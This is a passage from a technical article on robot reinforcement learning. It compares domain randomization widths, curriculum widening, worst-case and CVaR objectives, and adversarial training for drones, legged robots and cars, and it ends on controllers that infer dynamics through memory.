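Part of the margin these drones leave comes from the reward rather than from randomization. Using a simplified model of the 5-inch drone, Ferede and colleagues calculated that the fastest possible lap takes 1.07 seconds. Their fastest learned controller took 1.6 seconds in simulation. When they required the calculated path to go through the center of every gate, its lap time rose to 1.53 seconds, close to the learned controller's. The reward measures progress towards gate centers, so the learned controllers stay well away from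 the edges whatever their training range.

Each row of the table comes from a single trained controller, so small irregularities, such as the 20% controller passing more simulated gates than the 10% one, may be due to chance in training. The drop at 30% is much less likely to be due to chance, because it appears on both drones and in both simulated and real flight.

### One controller for two different drones

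Ranges of 30% either side of each drone's values were still too narrow to cover both drones. Normalized thrust is 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch one, so the 3-inch drone's range ends at 18.6 and the 5-inch drone's begins at 19.0. Controllers trained for one drone crashed almost every time in simulations of the other. Ferede and colleagues therefore trained the shared controller on ranges that included both drones, such as 10 to 30 for thrust.

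The shared controller was trained with the widest variation, yet on both simulated drones it flew faster and crashed more often than the 30% controller, so wider variation does not simply add caution. On the simulated 3-inch drone, it flew at about 8.6 m/s and crashed in 5.4% of runs, while the 30% controller flew at 6.9 m/s and never crashed. Despite its speed, the shared controller passed 40 gates per run to the other's 41, because it flew a longer path. In real flight, it was again faster on the 5-inch drone. On the real 3-inch drone, the two flew at the same speed, but the shared controller passed only 31 gates to the other's 37.

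Nobody has established why, but the 3-inch drone may be an unusual case within the wide ranges. Its motors' effect on pitch lies between 196 and 280, while the shared controller trained on values from 200 to 800, and only about one draw in eight falls below 280. Training for the average may therefore have produced a controller that flew faster because this earned more reward on the other drones, even though it caused more crashes on drones like this one. A similar trade-off appeared on the bend with uncertain grip when the range became very wide.

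The shared controller's wide ranges also allowed less variation between motors than the 30% training did. In the 30% training, each motor had its own random factor. If the draws were independent, many simulated drones were lopsided, with one motor much more effective than its neighbor. For roll, the 5-inch drone's coefficients are around 700, so each could be off by about 210. The shared controller trained on drones that varied a great deal in overall size, but their four motors differed from a common value by at most 50, and for yaw did not differ at all. A lopsided drone may be harder to fly fast than one that is merely bigger or smaller. A simple test would be to repeat the 30% training with one common factor for all four motors and see whether the controller regains the lost speed.

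A single percentage is a poor summary of how much uncertainty a controller has trained on, because two designers who both report "30% randomization" may have simulated very different sets of machines.

### Wider ranges that add little robustness

The four-legged robot that Xie and colleagues studied, whose trot became slower with randomization, had little need for it. The robot's real delay was very short, and the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value. In simulation, the trotting controller trained without randomization could handle about 9 kg of extra mass and a delay of 17 milliseconds, and the real robot did about as well on both tests. Xie and colleagues still tried ranges typical of the field, varying mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, the stiffness of the motors' position control by 20 newton-meters per radian, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

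They also tried these ranges on two deliberately weakened designs to see whether randomization could make them work. With randomization, the pacing gait without velocity sensing could carry less mass, even though mass was among the randomized quantities. In a trot with motor control four times as stiff as usual, randomization raised the tolerable delay from 17 to 41 milliseconds, but it lowered the sideways push the robot could withstand from 18 to 12 newtons and the steepest slope it could descend from 5 degrees to 1. Neither design worked on the real robot, with or without randomization. The pacing robot had no measurement of how fast it was drifting sideways, and varying the physics cannot supply one. Adding sideways pushes to the training did not help either.

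Varying only the delay gave a better result. Xie and colleagues trained a controller with delays of up to 20 milliseconds and kept everything else at its nominal value. It tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds instead of 17, both in simulation and on the robot. They conclude that designers should randomize only quantities with significant modeling errors. They did not report this controller's top speed, so we can't tell whether varying the delay caused the slower trot. That is plausible, because a controller that acts on old measurements has to react less sharply to avoid overcorrecting, but it is also a conjecture.

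Too little variation can also reduce performance. The comparison of ranges discussed earlier, from *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. The main settings, and the error in following a commanded forward speed, were as follows.

| Ranges | Link mass | Motor strength | Delay | Forward speed error |
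|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 0 to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | 0 to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 0 to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The test used nominal settings, but in a different simulator from the one used for training. The second simulator computes contacts and motor behavior differently, and a narrowly trained controller is more likely to depend on the first one's peculiarities, which may explain why the narrow ranges did worst. Sideways and turning speeds hardly depended on the ranges. A robot can miss its commanded speed by being slow, fast or unsteady, so the higher error under wide ranges doesn't necessarily mean caution. In another nominal test in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, the controller trained with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s when told to walk at 0.8 m/s,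 which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.2 m/s.

One form of variation in the same experiments did not reduce nominal accuracy. Instead of varying most of the physical quantities, the training program added torques to the joints, computed by a small neural network with new random weights in every episode. Half of the simulated robots received no added torques, which was necessary for a proper gait to develop. The resulting controller had a forward speed error of 0.134 m/s. On simulated robots drawn from the reference ranges, it completed 99.7% of runs, compared with 94.1% for the controller trained on those ranges. How the variation enters the simulation can therefore matter more than its width, and leaving a large share of episodes undisturbed may help preserve nominal performance.

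### A bicycle that randomization did not slow

Contrary to the usual expectation, the bicycle robot was slightly faster with randomization than without it. Jenelten and colleagues' results by difficulty level show that on the easiest trails, the robot averaged 2.74 m/s with randomization and 2.41 m/s without it. On the two hardest levels, the speeds were within 0.01 m/s of each other. The version without randomization survived more often, and its advantage grew from 1 percentage point on the easiest trails to 10 on the hardest.

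The difference in speed may have arisen because the comparison disabled all the randomized quantities together, along with the sensor noise. One of these quantities was the robot's forward speed at the start of each episode, which varied between 0 and 2 m/s. Jenelten and colleagues found this especially useful, because a controller learns to ride stably almost at once when the bicycle is already rolling. The slower controller may therefore have trained without a learning aid as well as without uncertainty about its physics, and it may not have caught up within 3,000 training iterations. This is again a conjecture.

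Starting conditions also had a large effect on a drifting car. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) reports the effect of removing one kind of variation from training at a time. In 100 simulated trials on unusually varied tires, the fully randomized controller succeeded 75% of the time. Success fell to 46% without varied starting states in training, but only to 73% without varied tires, even though the test varied the tires. Starting states are not part of the dynamics, so experiments that compare training with and without randomization should keep them the same in both versions.

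### Widening the range as the controller improves

Wide ranges can also make training fail. Under extreme physics, a controller early in training falls over immediately, and it learns little from an episode that lasts half a second. The resulting controller will be slow or clumsy because it is badly trained, and a designer might mistake this for caution.

OpenAI's robot hand, which turned the faces of a Rubik's cube, was an early demonstration of gradually widening the ranges of simulated physics. Training began with no randomization, and the program added more as the hand improved. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) compares this method with training from scratch on fixed ranges of several widths. The controller trained on gradually widening ranges performed well in an unfamiliar simulator much sooner than any trained on a fixed range, and training took longer when the fixed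 range was wider. The paper suggests that training from scratch would not succeed at all if the task were hard enough and the range wide enough.

Gradual widening also helps diagnose why a controller is slow. Suppose a controller trained on a fixed range of 30% is slow. If a second controller, trained by gradually widening the range to 30%, is fast, the first was slow because of poor training. If the second is just as slow and fails less often than a controller trained on a narrower range, caution is the better explanation.

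*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) turns the choice of width into an optimization problem. The designer picks a success rate α, and the program searches for the broadest distribution of dynamics on which the controller still succeeds at least that often. It measures breadth by entropy, the average of −log ν(ξ), where ν(ξ) is the probability density of the dynamics ξ. For a single quantity drawn evenly from a range of width w, the entropy is log w, and for independent quantities the logarithms add up. Doubling the range of any quantity therefore adds log 2, so the program can increase entropy most by widening the ranges of the quantities that affect success least. A lower α allows a broader distribution, and the resulting controller may do better on unfamiliar dynamics even though it fails more often in training.

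If success means only reaching the goal, a controller can keep its success rate up on a wider distribution by slowing down, and the program will then widen the distribution further. This could produce the caution that a designer who cares about speed hoped to avoid. Including a time limit or a speed target in the definition of success would prevent that outcome.

In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for a four-legged robot. They sort the physical quantities into seven groups and widen one group at a time, keeping the others at the last ranges the controller mastered. After training on a wider range, the controller must pass two tests. On the new range, its episodes must last at least 85% of the full length, and its error in following commands must be small enough. On the previous range, neither the rise in its error nor the fall in its reward may exceed 5%. If it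 fails either test, the program restores the last good controller and tries a smaller step, 40% of the way from the mastered range to the failed one.

Training collapsed when it used the final ranges from the start, and also when the ranges widened gradually without the option of going back. When going back was allowed, an early failure was often temporary. The controller failed its first attempt at a wider range of motor properties after about 4,500 training iterations, but later mastered a much wider one. Bai and colleagues also examined 1,509 training periods from earlier runs to see whether testing the controller on the previous range was useful. Of the periods that passed the tests on both the new and previous ranges, 86% led to further progress. Only 56% did when episodes were long and accurate on the new range but the controller had got worse on the previous one.

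The second test limits the loss of performance at each step, but not over the whole of training, because each comparison is with the latest mastered range, which moves outwards. If the error rose by the permitted 5% ten times in a row, it would end up 63% higher. To preserve nominal performance, a designer should also compare every new controller with the original one on the nominal system.

Designers can also keep the range fixed and sample its difficult parts more often. Mehta and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, where weaker engines make landing harder. A controller trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained evenly across it. Since designers seldom know in advance which settings are hard, Mehta and colleagues train a second network to tell runs with varied physics from runs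 with reference physics. They then sample settings more often if their runs are easy to recognize, because the controller evidently behaves differently there. This gives difficult conditions more weight in the average and is a step towards training for the worst case. Bai and colleagues tested their version of the method on the four-legged robot, without tuning it for the test, and it succeeded in 14.7% of runs with all seven groups shifted at once, against 36.8% for their best controller.

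### Which quantities to vary, and when a range is too wide

Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. A designer who spends an afternoon timing a robot's actual delay may be able to replace a range of 0 to 20 milliseconds with one of 2 to 5. A controller trained on the narrower range also has less reason to be cautious.

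For each remaining quantity, the designer can estimate the largest plausible error and compare it with the largest error the existing controller tolerates. Measuring that tolerance requires no retraining, since the designer only has to change the quantity gradually in the simulator until the controller fails. If the tolerance is smaller than the plausible error, or only slightly larger, the quantity belongs on the list to randomize. On Xie and colleagues' robot, the controller tolerated more than four times the real delay before anyone randomized it, so there was no reason to add delay to the list. Because errors can combine, it is worth repeating the check with several quantities changed together.

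Quantities that depend on each other should vary together. A heavier payload raises the robot's mass and inertia and usually moves its center of mass. Sampling these three separately produces physically impossible robots, and Lee warns that implausible combinations can teach a controller the wrong behavior. The same problem arises with the friction values and the drone motors above.

Varying a few quantities is usually better than varying many. If four quantities vary independently, all four fall in their worst quarter in only one episode in 256. Each added quantity makes such combinations rarer, so training for the average gives them less weight. Bai and colleagues got their best result by widening the ranges for only four of their seven groups of quantities: motor properties, mass, outside disturbances and the center of mass. When all seven groups were shifted in testing, this controller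 succeeded in 36.8% of runs, compared with 28.1% for one trained on all seven. Training on all seven did help with the three groups that the other controller's training left out. When only friction and other contact properties were shifted, for example, the controller trained on all seven succeeded in 98.5% of runs, compared with 94.5% for the other. Jenelten and colleagues also varied far fewer quantities than the team that had first worked with their bicycle robot, but over wider ranges, and found the result easier to tune. They saw no clear benefit from varying the motors' control gains.

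Simulation alone cannot show which quantities to stop randomizing. Leaving out random disturbances raised the drifting car's simulated success rate from 75% to 80%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 trials. But according to *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, only the fully randomized controller worked on the real car. The bicycle robot likewise needed randomization only outside the simulator. Simulated tests cannot measure how well a controller handles effects the simulator omits, and protecting against those effects is one of the main reasons to randomize.

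To find out whether a range is too wide, the designer can repeat the earlier matched comparison at several widths, using the same set of plausible dynamics for every controller. The range is too wide once nominal performance keeps falling but the failure rate does not. When the range for the 5-inch drone was widened from 20 to 30%, the drone passed 9 fewer gates per simulated run, while crashes fell from 3 to 1 in 1,000, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The real drone passed about 7 fewer gates per flight, and it had already completed all three flights at 20%. A range of 20% was therefore wide enough, unless the owner expected the drone to change a good deal, for instance through damage or a new battery.

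Two other measures are less reliable than they look. The first is the gap between simulated and real performance, which can shrink even as real performance gets worse. On the 5-inch drone, the gap in reward shrank from 23 at 10% to 18 at 20% and 11 at 30%, but only because simulated reward fell faster than real reward, which went from about 72 to 71 and then 63. The second is a clean record in a few real trials. A controller that fails in 60% of flights still has a 6% chance of completing three in a row, so three good flights cannot show that a wider range has made a drone safer.

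When a range turns out to be too wide, the designer can narrow the range of one quantity at a time and retrain. If speed recovers and failures on the plausible dynamics do not increase, the wider range was causing unnecessary caution. If speed recovers but failures increase, the caution was useful, and whether to keep it depends on how serious a failure would be.

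## Training for the worst case and against an adversary

Domain randomization maximizes average performance, so a controller may fail in a few difficult conditions if it does well in the rest. On the bend with very uncertain grip, this made the best speed higher and more dangerous. A designer who cannot accept such failures can give bad conditions more weight, either by training only on the worst of the sampled conditions or by training a second learner to produce bad ones. Both approaches are meant to make a controller more robust, but whether they also make it cautious depends mainly on whether extra effort can prevent the failures.

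### Average, tail and worst case

Domain randomization maximizes the average of J(θ, ξ), the expected return under dynamics ξ. Worst-case design instead maximizes J under the least favorable ξ, however unlikely that ξ is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of J over the worst fraction ε of the dynamics, so it equals the ordinary average at ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks towards zero.

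The earlier example of the bend shows how much the choice matters. Grip there lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the car's reward is its speed v, or zero if it crashes. If the probability of a crash is q, and q is below ε, crashes make up a share q/ε of the worst fraction ε of outcomes, so CVaR is v(1 − q/ε).

| Objective | Best speed | Crash risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.775 | 25% | 0.581 |
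| Worst half of roads (ε = 0.5) | 0.577 | 8% | 0.529 |
| Worst quarter of roads (ε = 0.25) | 0.447 | 0% | 0.447 |
| Single worst road | 0.447 | 0% | 0.447 |

When ε falls to a quarter, the car already drives as slowly as it would under a worst-case design. As before, the car is cautious only because it loses its reward if it crashes. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) also relies on accidents lowering the reward. Its method predicts the result of each plan with several learned models of the dynamics and scores the plan by its low-reward outcomes. This can keep a car away from walls without anyone labeling walls as dangerous, because a car that hits a wall doesn't reach its goal. To avoid harm that doesn't lower the reward, the method needs training data in which someone has marked the dangerous states.

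CVaR can also cover uncertainty unrelated to the machine's own physics. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses it for a self-driving car, where the bad outcomes come from the unpredictable behavior of other road users.

### Training on the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) ran an early test of CVaR with neural networks in *EPOpt*. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper whose reward at each step was one point for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a very small penalty for effort. A fall ended the episode. Torso mass varied between 3 and 9 around a mean of 6, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied.

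Rajeswaran and colleagues trained each controller for 200 rounds. In each round, the program drew 240 hoppers and ran one episode on each. It used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds, and after that only those with the lowest returns. With ε = 0.1, this meant updating the controller on 24 episodes and discarding the other 216. The program ranked episodes rather than hoppers, so an unlucky fall by an easy hopper could be among the 24. After training, the researchers tested each controller on a grid of different hoppers.

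| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical hopper | 1710 | 414 | 1323 | 3272 |
| Varied hoppers, all episodes (ε = 1) | 3224 | 1354 | 3461 | 3604 |
| Worst fifth (ε = 0.2) | 3097 | 1833 | 3362 | 3483 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 | 3396 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 | 3083 |

Training on the worst tenth more than doubled the 10th percentile score and lowered both the mean and the median by 5%. A hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points for that alone, so the median hopper was probably about 7% slower. This slight loss of speed, with far fewer disastrous runs, looks like caution, but the figures cover the whole grid and do not isolate the nominal hopper. In a simpler experiment that varied only the mass, Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no drop in score at any mass.

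Training on the worst twentieth instead of the worst tenth lowered the mean by another 174 points. It also lowered the 10th percentile, so the extra pessimism gave very little protection.

### A second learner that pushes

Sampling the worst conditions requires a list of quantities to vary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) avoided the list by treating errors in the model as extra forces. For example, higher friction than expected acts like a force opposing the motion at the point of contact. They trained an adversary to apply such forces to chosen points on the machine.

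The controller and the adversary both start with random networks. At every step of an episode, both observe the state and act, and the adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward. The program holds the adversary fixed while it improves the controller for a number of updates, then holds the controller fixed while it improves the adversary, and repeats until neither changes much. An adversary that never changed would not be enough, because the controller could learn to counter its particular behavior.

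The designer limits how hard the adversary can push, and this limit serves the same purpose as ε. If the limit is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising it concentrates training on worse outcomes, and if it is too high, the controller can't do the task.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers with an adversary and 50 without one on each of five simulated machines. In tests with no disturbance, adversarial training gave a higher mean return on four machines, and the two methods did equally well on the fifth, a pendulum on a cart. The table gives the return of the best controller from each method, also with no disturbance.

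| Machine | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Center of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs and a torso) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best half-cheetah and walker gained 7% and 8%, while the best swimmer and hopper lost about 1%. These machines earn most of their reward by moving forward, so adversarial training evidently did not slow them down. The advantage was larger in the means, probably because training was more reliable. Pinto and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as the walker, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable gait, and failed runs lower the mean. The adversarially trained controllers also kept more of their return when the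 torso mass or the friction changed.

### Why the response can be more forceful

The one-dimensional machine from earlier shows why a controller protected against an adversary need not be gentle. The machine's next state is x′ = x + u + w, where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance now chosen by the adversary. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u². The adversary tries to raise the total, but incurs its own penalty of 4w² per step. Without an adversary, the best feedback gain is 0.618.

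Let Px² again be the future cost from state x, now minus the adversary's charges. After the controller has acted, the state would be y = x + u without a disturbance. The adversary chooses w to maximize

P(y + w)² − 4w²,

and the best choice is w = Py/(4 − P), provided that P is below 4. This pushes the machine further in the direction in which it has already strayed. Putting it back into the expression gives a future cost of Py²/(1 − P/4), so the adversary has in effect made every remaining deviation more expensive. The controller then minimizes

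u² + P(x + u)²/(1 − P/4),

which gives u = −kx with k = P/(1 + 0.75P). Adding the cost x² of the current deviation gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + 0.75P).

The solution is P = 1.758 and k = 0.758, so the controller pushes 23% harder than it would without the adversary. The adversary adds a disturbance of 0.19x at each step, which has the same effect as a stronger drift. Uncertain drift also raised the gain.

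With no disturbance, the higher gain raises the control cost by about 3%, from 1.618x² to 1.673x². Against an adversary that exploits each controller as well as it can, the higher gain lowers the cost by about 8%, from 1.921x² to 1.758x². The controller gives up some nominal performance for protection against the adversary, but it applies larger forces and makes faster corrections.

As the charge for the adversary's effort falls to 2w², the gain rises further, to 1. Below that charge, no controller can keep the cost finite. This is the linear counterpart of an adversary strong enough to make the task impossible.

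Pinto and colleagues saw similar behavior in their pendulum's adversary. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under it. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have countered it by slowing down.

### When an adversary does produce caution

In the linear machine, more effort always helps against a disturbance. Even when an adversary can halve the actuator's strength, the best gain rises, to 0.78, because the controller can partly compensate by pushing harder. Real motors and brakes have a maximum output, and the only protection against situations that require more is to avoid them.

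A car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop before an obstacle, where v is its speed and a is its strongest deceleration. If an adversary can halve a, the car can't compensate by braking harder, and its highest safe speed falls by 29%. Milder interference also lowers the safe speed, but by less. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes adversaries that occasionally replace the controller's action and others that alter every action slightly. Suppose the car's action is a weighted average of the controller's command (90%) and the adversary's (10%), and that full braking and full acceleration are equally strong. An adversary that always demands full acceleration then reduces the strongest braking to 80% of its original value, and the highest safe speed falls by 11%.

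An adversary that controls grip has the same effect on the bend. It always picks the most slippery road in the range, so the car slows to 0.447 and never crashes. Near a drop, caution means keeping away from the edge. If an adversary can shove a robot 30 cm sideways before it can react, and a fall forfeits enough reward, the best route stays at least 30 cm from the edge even if it is longer.

Adversarial training should therefore produce caution when failures are heavily penalized and the controller can't prevent them by acting more strongly once trouble begins. If stronger action can cancel the disturbances, training is more likely to make the controller forceful.

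### Tasks that no controller could solve

A worst-case objective trains a controller against the adversary's most damaging choice, even if that choice makes the task impossible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and a failed attempt incurs a penalty. The adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try, even though in use the bowl would always be in an unlocked one.

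Impossible tasks can also make a controller reckless. In another experiment by Lanier and colleagues, the controller searches a small platform surrounded by lava for a goal that it can't see. It loses 1 point for each step without finding the goal, for up to 20 steps. Entering the lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava, where the controller could not collect it. Searching for all 20 steps would then lose the controller 20 points, so it learned to jump into the lava immediately. Domain randomization led to the same behavior, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

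Lanier and colleagues propose restricting the adversary to feasible tasks. The designer sets a return λ, and a task counts as feasible if some controller could earn at least λ on it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing any other task. If the grip on the bend can range from 0 to 2, an unrestricted adversary can choose a road with no grip, where every speed earns zero. The worst-case return is then the same at every speed, and even the smallest crash penalty would make standing still the best choice. With λ = 0.5, only roads with a grip of at least 0.25 count as feasible, and the speed with the best worst-case return is 0.5.

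The restricted adversary produced the best worst-case result on feasible goals in the lava task. Lanier and colleagues also tested three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with an adversary that could choose overwhelming horizontal forces. Unrestricted worst-case training consistently failed there, but controllers trained against the restricted adversary learned. The restricted method takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate controller on a task to estimate whether the task is feasible. The designer also has to choose λ, and a low value allows very hard tasks again.

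Minimizing regret needs no such threshold. Regret is the best return any controller could earn on a task minus the return this controller earns. Minimax regret makes the largest regret across tasks as small as possible. An impossible task produces no regret, because no controller could do better on it, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

Regret counts a missed opportunity like a failure, so minimizing it can remove useful caution. On the bend with grip from 0 to 2, a car driving at speed v can lose almost v by crashing on a road just too slippery for that speed, or √2 − v by driving too slowly on the road with the most grip. The larger of these two losses is smallest at v = 0.707, where the car crashes on a quarter of the roads. In the lava task, minimizing regret led the adversary to choose mostly safe goals, but the controller's worst result on those goals was still not the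 best possible. On the simulated robots, minimizing regret sometimes matched the restricted adversary, for example on the half-cheetah at the highest of three values of λ, but in other cases it left the controller vulnerable.

### Limiting pessimism about unlikely conditions

A feasible condition can still be too unlikely to deserve much weight. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train several adversaries at once and maximize the controller's average return against the few that lower it most. Using several adversaries also makes training less likely to settle on a weak one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) had already found that new adversaries could easily exploit a controller trained against only one. Its method trains the controller against a whole population and weights every member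 equally.

Dong and colleagues compared these methods on three machines, with ten random seeds. For the "attacked" columns, they froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. The scores are normalized returns.

| Training | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, attacked | Half-cheetah, undisturbed | Half-cheetah, attacked | Walker, undisturbed | Walker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
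| No adversary | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| One adversary | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Whole population | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Worst few | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Averaging over the worst few adversaries gave the best score under attack on every machine and sacrificed almost no performance without a disturbance. If the method had only made the controller less pessimistic, its score under attack should have fallen. The improvement in both scores suggests much of the benefit came from better training. Pinto and colleagues found that training against a single adversary also improved undisturbed scores, but this comparison shows hardly any such gain, and the half-cheetah did slightly worse. The walker's undisturbed scores had standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.44 for the three methods other than the whole population,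 so the small differences among those three mean little.

Designers can also limit how much nominal return a controller gives up for robustness. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) point out that a controller that does the same thing whatever it observes is perfectly robust to sensor noise. They therefore look for the most robust controller whose nominal return is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) instead maximize the nominal return subject to a minimum worst-case return, and the program puts more weight on robustness whenever the controller falls short of that minimum.

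Both methods were built to handle sensor errors, but the same limits make sense for uncertain dynamics. In the linear example, limiting the rise in nominal control cost to 1% would keep the gain at 0.69 instead of 0.758.

### Adversaries that prevent learning

Strong adversaries can stop a controller from learning even when the task is possible. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training was unstable when they used only the worst small fraction of episodes from the beginning. A controller trained only on its failures learns which movements to avoid but may not explore enough to find good ones, so they used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds.

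Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same problem in a task where the controller had to swing a pendulum up from a hanging position. The robust methods they tested for comparison never learned to do it. By the earlier test, this is weakness rather than caution, since those methods fail on the nominal system too. Their own method chooses the controller's actions by assuming the most favorable dynamics that the data allow, and the adversary's actions by assuming the least favorable. The optimism encourages exploration and shrinks as data accumulate. The resulting controller learned to swing the pendulum up, and it lost less performance under growing disturbances than one trained by a similar method with no adversary.

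A walking robot can also spend most of its adversarial training on the ground. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded a simulated walker's states during standard adversarial training. In many of them its torso was low and its speed was close to zero, so it had little chance to learn to walk well. They changed the reward so that the adversary loses points when the walker is already in danger. The adversary then attacks less when the walker is close to falling and harder when it is stable. Training went much worse when the adversary instead attacked harder near a fall.

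Wu and colleagues call their method risk-sensitive, but the risk term changes only the adversary's reward, so it gives the controller no new reason to avoid risk. They also penalize disagreement between two estimates of an action's value, to counter unintended pessimism. Many learning algorithms keep two such estimates and use the lower one to avoid overconfidence. An adversary makes the estimates disagree more, so the lower one can be far too low.

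Against new adversaries, the walker trained with both changes scored 300, compared with 258 for standard adversarial training. A hopper that only had to stand scored 190, compared with 153, but the standard deviations over five seeds were 191 and 112, so that difference could easily be chance. The evidence for the disagreement penalty is also mixed. A weight of 0.0001 raised the scores on all four test machines, 0.001 lowered them on all four, and 0.01 raised them again.

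### Crashes that the adversary overlooks

An adversary trained to lower the average return may never cause the rare disaster the designer fears most. It can earn a high reward by slowing a car down or pushing it off its line, while causing a crash may require many deliberate actions in the same direction. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a controller that never experiences such crashes in training will not learn to guard against them.

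They tested this on a simulated racing car. After the car had learned to drive, the adversary took one action after every ten of the controller's. Each learner made ten separate value estimates and used their variance to measure risk. The controller subtracted a tenth of this variance from each action's value, so it avoided actions on which the estimates disagreed, while the adversary added the same amount and so favored those actions. Lowering values where estimates disagree is also a common form of pessimism in offline learning.

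The training reward included an explicit penalty of 2.5 for damage or getting stuck, much larger than the reward for normal driving. The table shows the average crash penalty per episode, using each controller's best result.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten estimates, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
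| Random actions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against a trained adversary, the risk term hardly helped a car trained only with random disturbances. Adding it to adversarial training cut the average crash penalty per episode from 1.0 to 0.1, which corresponds to one crash in 25 episodes instead of one in 2.5 if each crash is penalized once. All the cars were trained with the same penalty for a crash, so that penalty alone cannot explain the difference. It did, however, give the adversary a stronger incentive to cause crashes and the controller a stronger incentive to avoid them.

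## Letting the controller work out the dynamics for itself

Training for the average case and training for the worst case both fix a compromise before the machine starts to move, such as taking a bend at the same speed whatever the grip. A controller that infers the dynamics as it operates can do better, and it may lose some of its caution in the process.

### Why a controller without memory has to hedge

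*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes the problem for quadrotors. Suppose a controller has trained on both weak and powerful drones, and the one it is flying tilts sharply. A weak drone has to abandon its task and recover at once, but a powerful one could carry on and correct the tilt later. A controller that sees only the current position, speed and tilt can't tell which drone it is flying, so it has to choose the action that saves the weak one.

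The controller can tell them apart if it remembers what it has just done. If it raised the thrust a tenth of a second ago and the drone hardly accelerated, the drone is probably heavy or underpowered.

Training under uncertain dynamics does not always make a controller gentler. In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to strike a puck of unknown friction and weight distribution into a goal beyond the arm's reach. Training with domain randomization produced one average strike, which succeeded 25.4% of the time. A softer strike would have been no safer, since a puck that stops short also misses the goal.

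### Histories, hidden states and adaptation modules

The simplest way to add memory is to include the last few states and actions in the controller's input. The controller then can't use anything older.

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates them with each new observation, rather than reading a fixed window of past observations. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 controllers, each on a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent network to imitate them all without telling it which quadrotor it was flying. The network has only 2,084 parameters and was never trained to estimate physical quantities, but a linear formula applied to its hidden state predicted the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, and the prediction improved during the flight. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing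 from 32 g to 2.4 kg. On one of them, its typical error in following a fast figure eight was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a controller trained for that drone alone.

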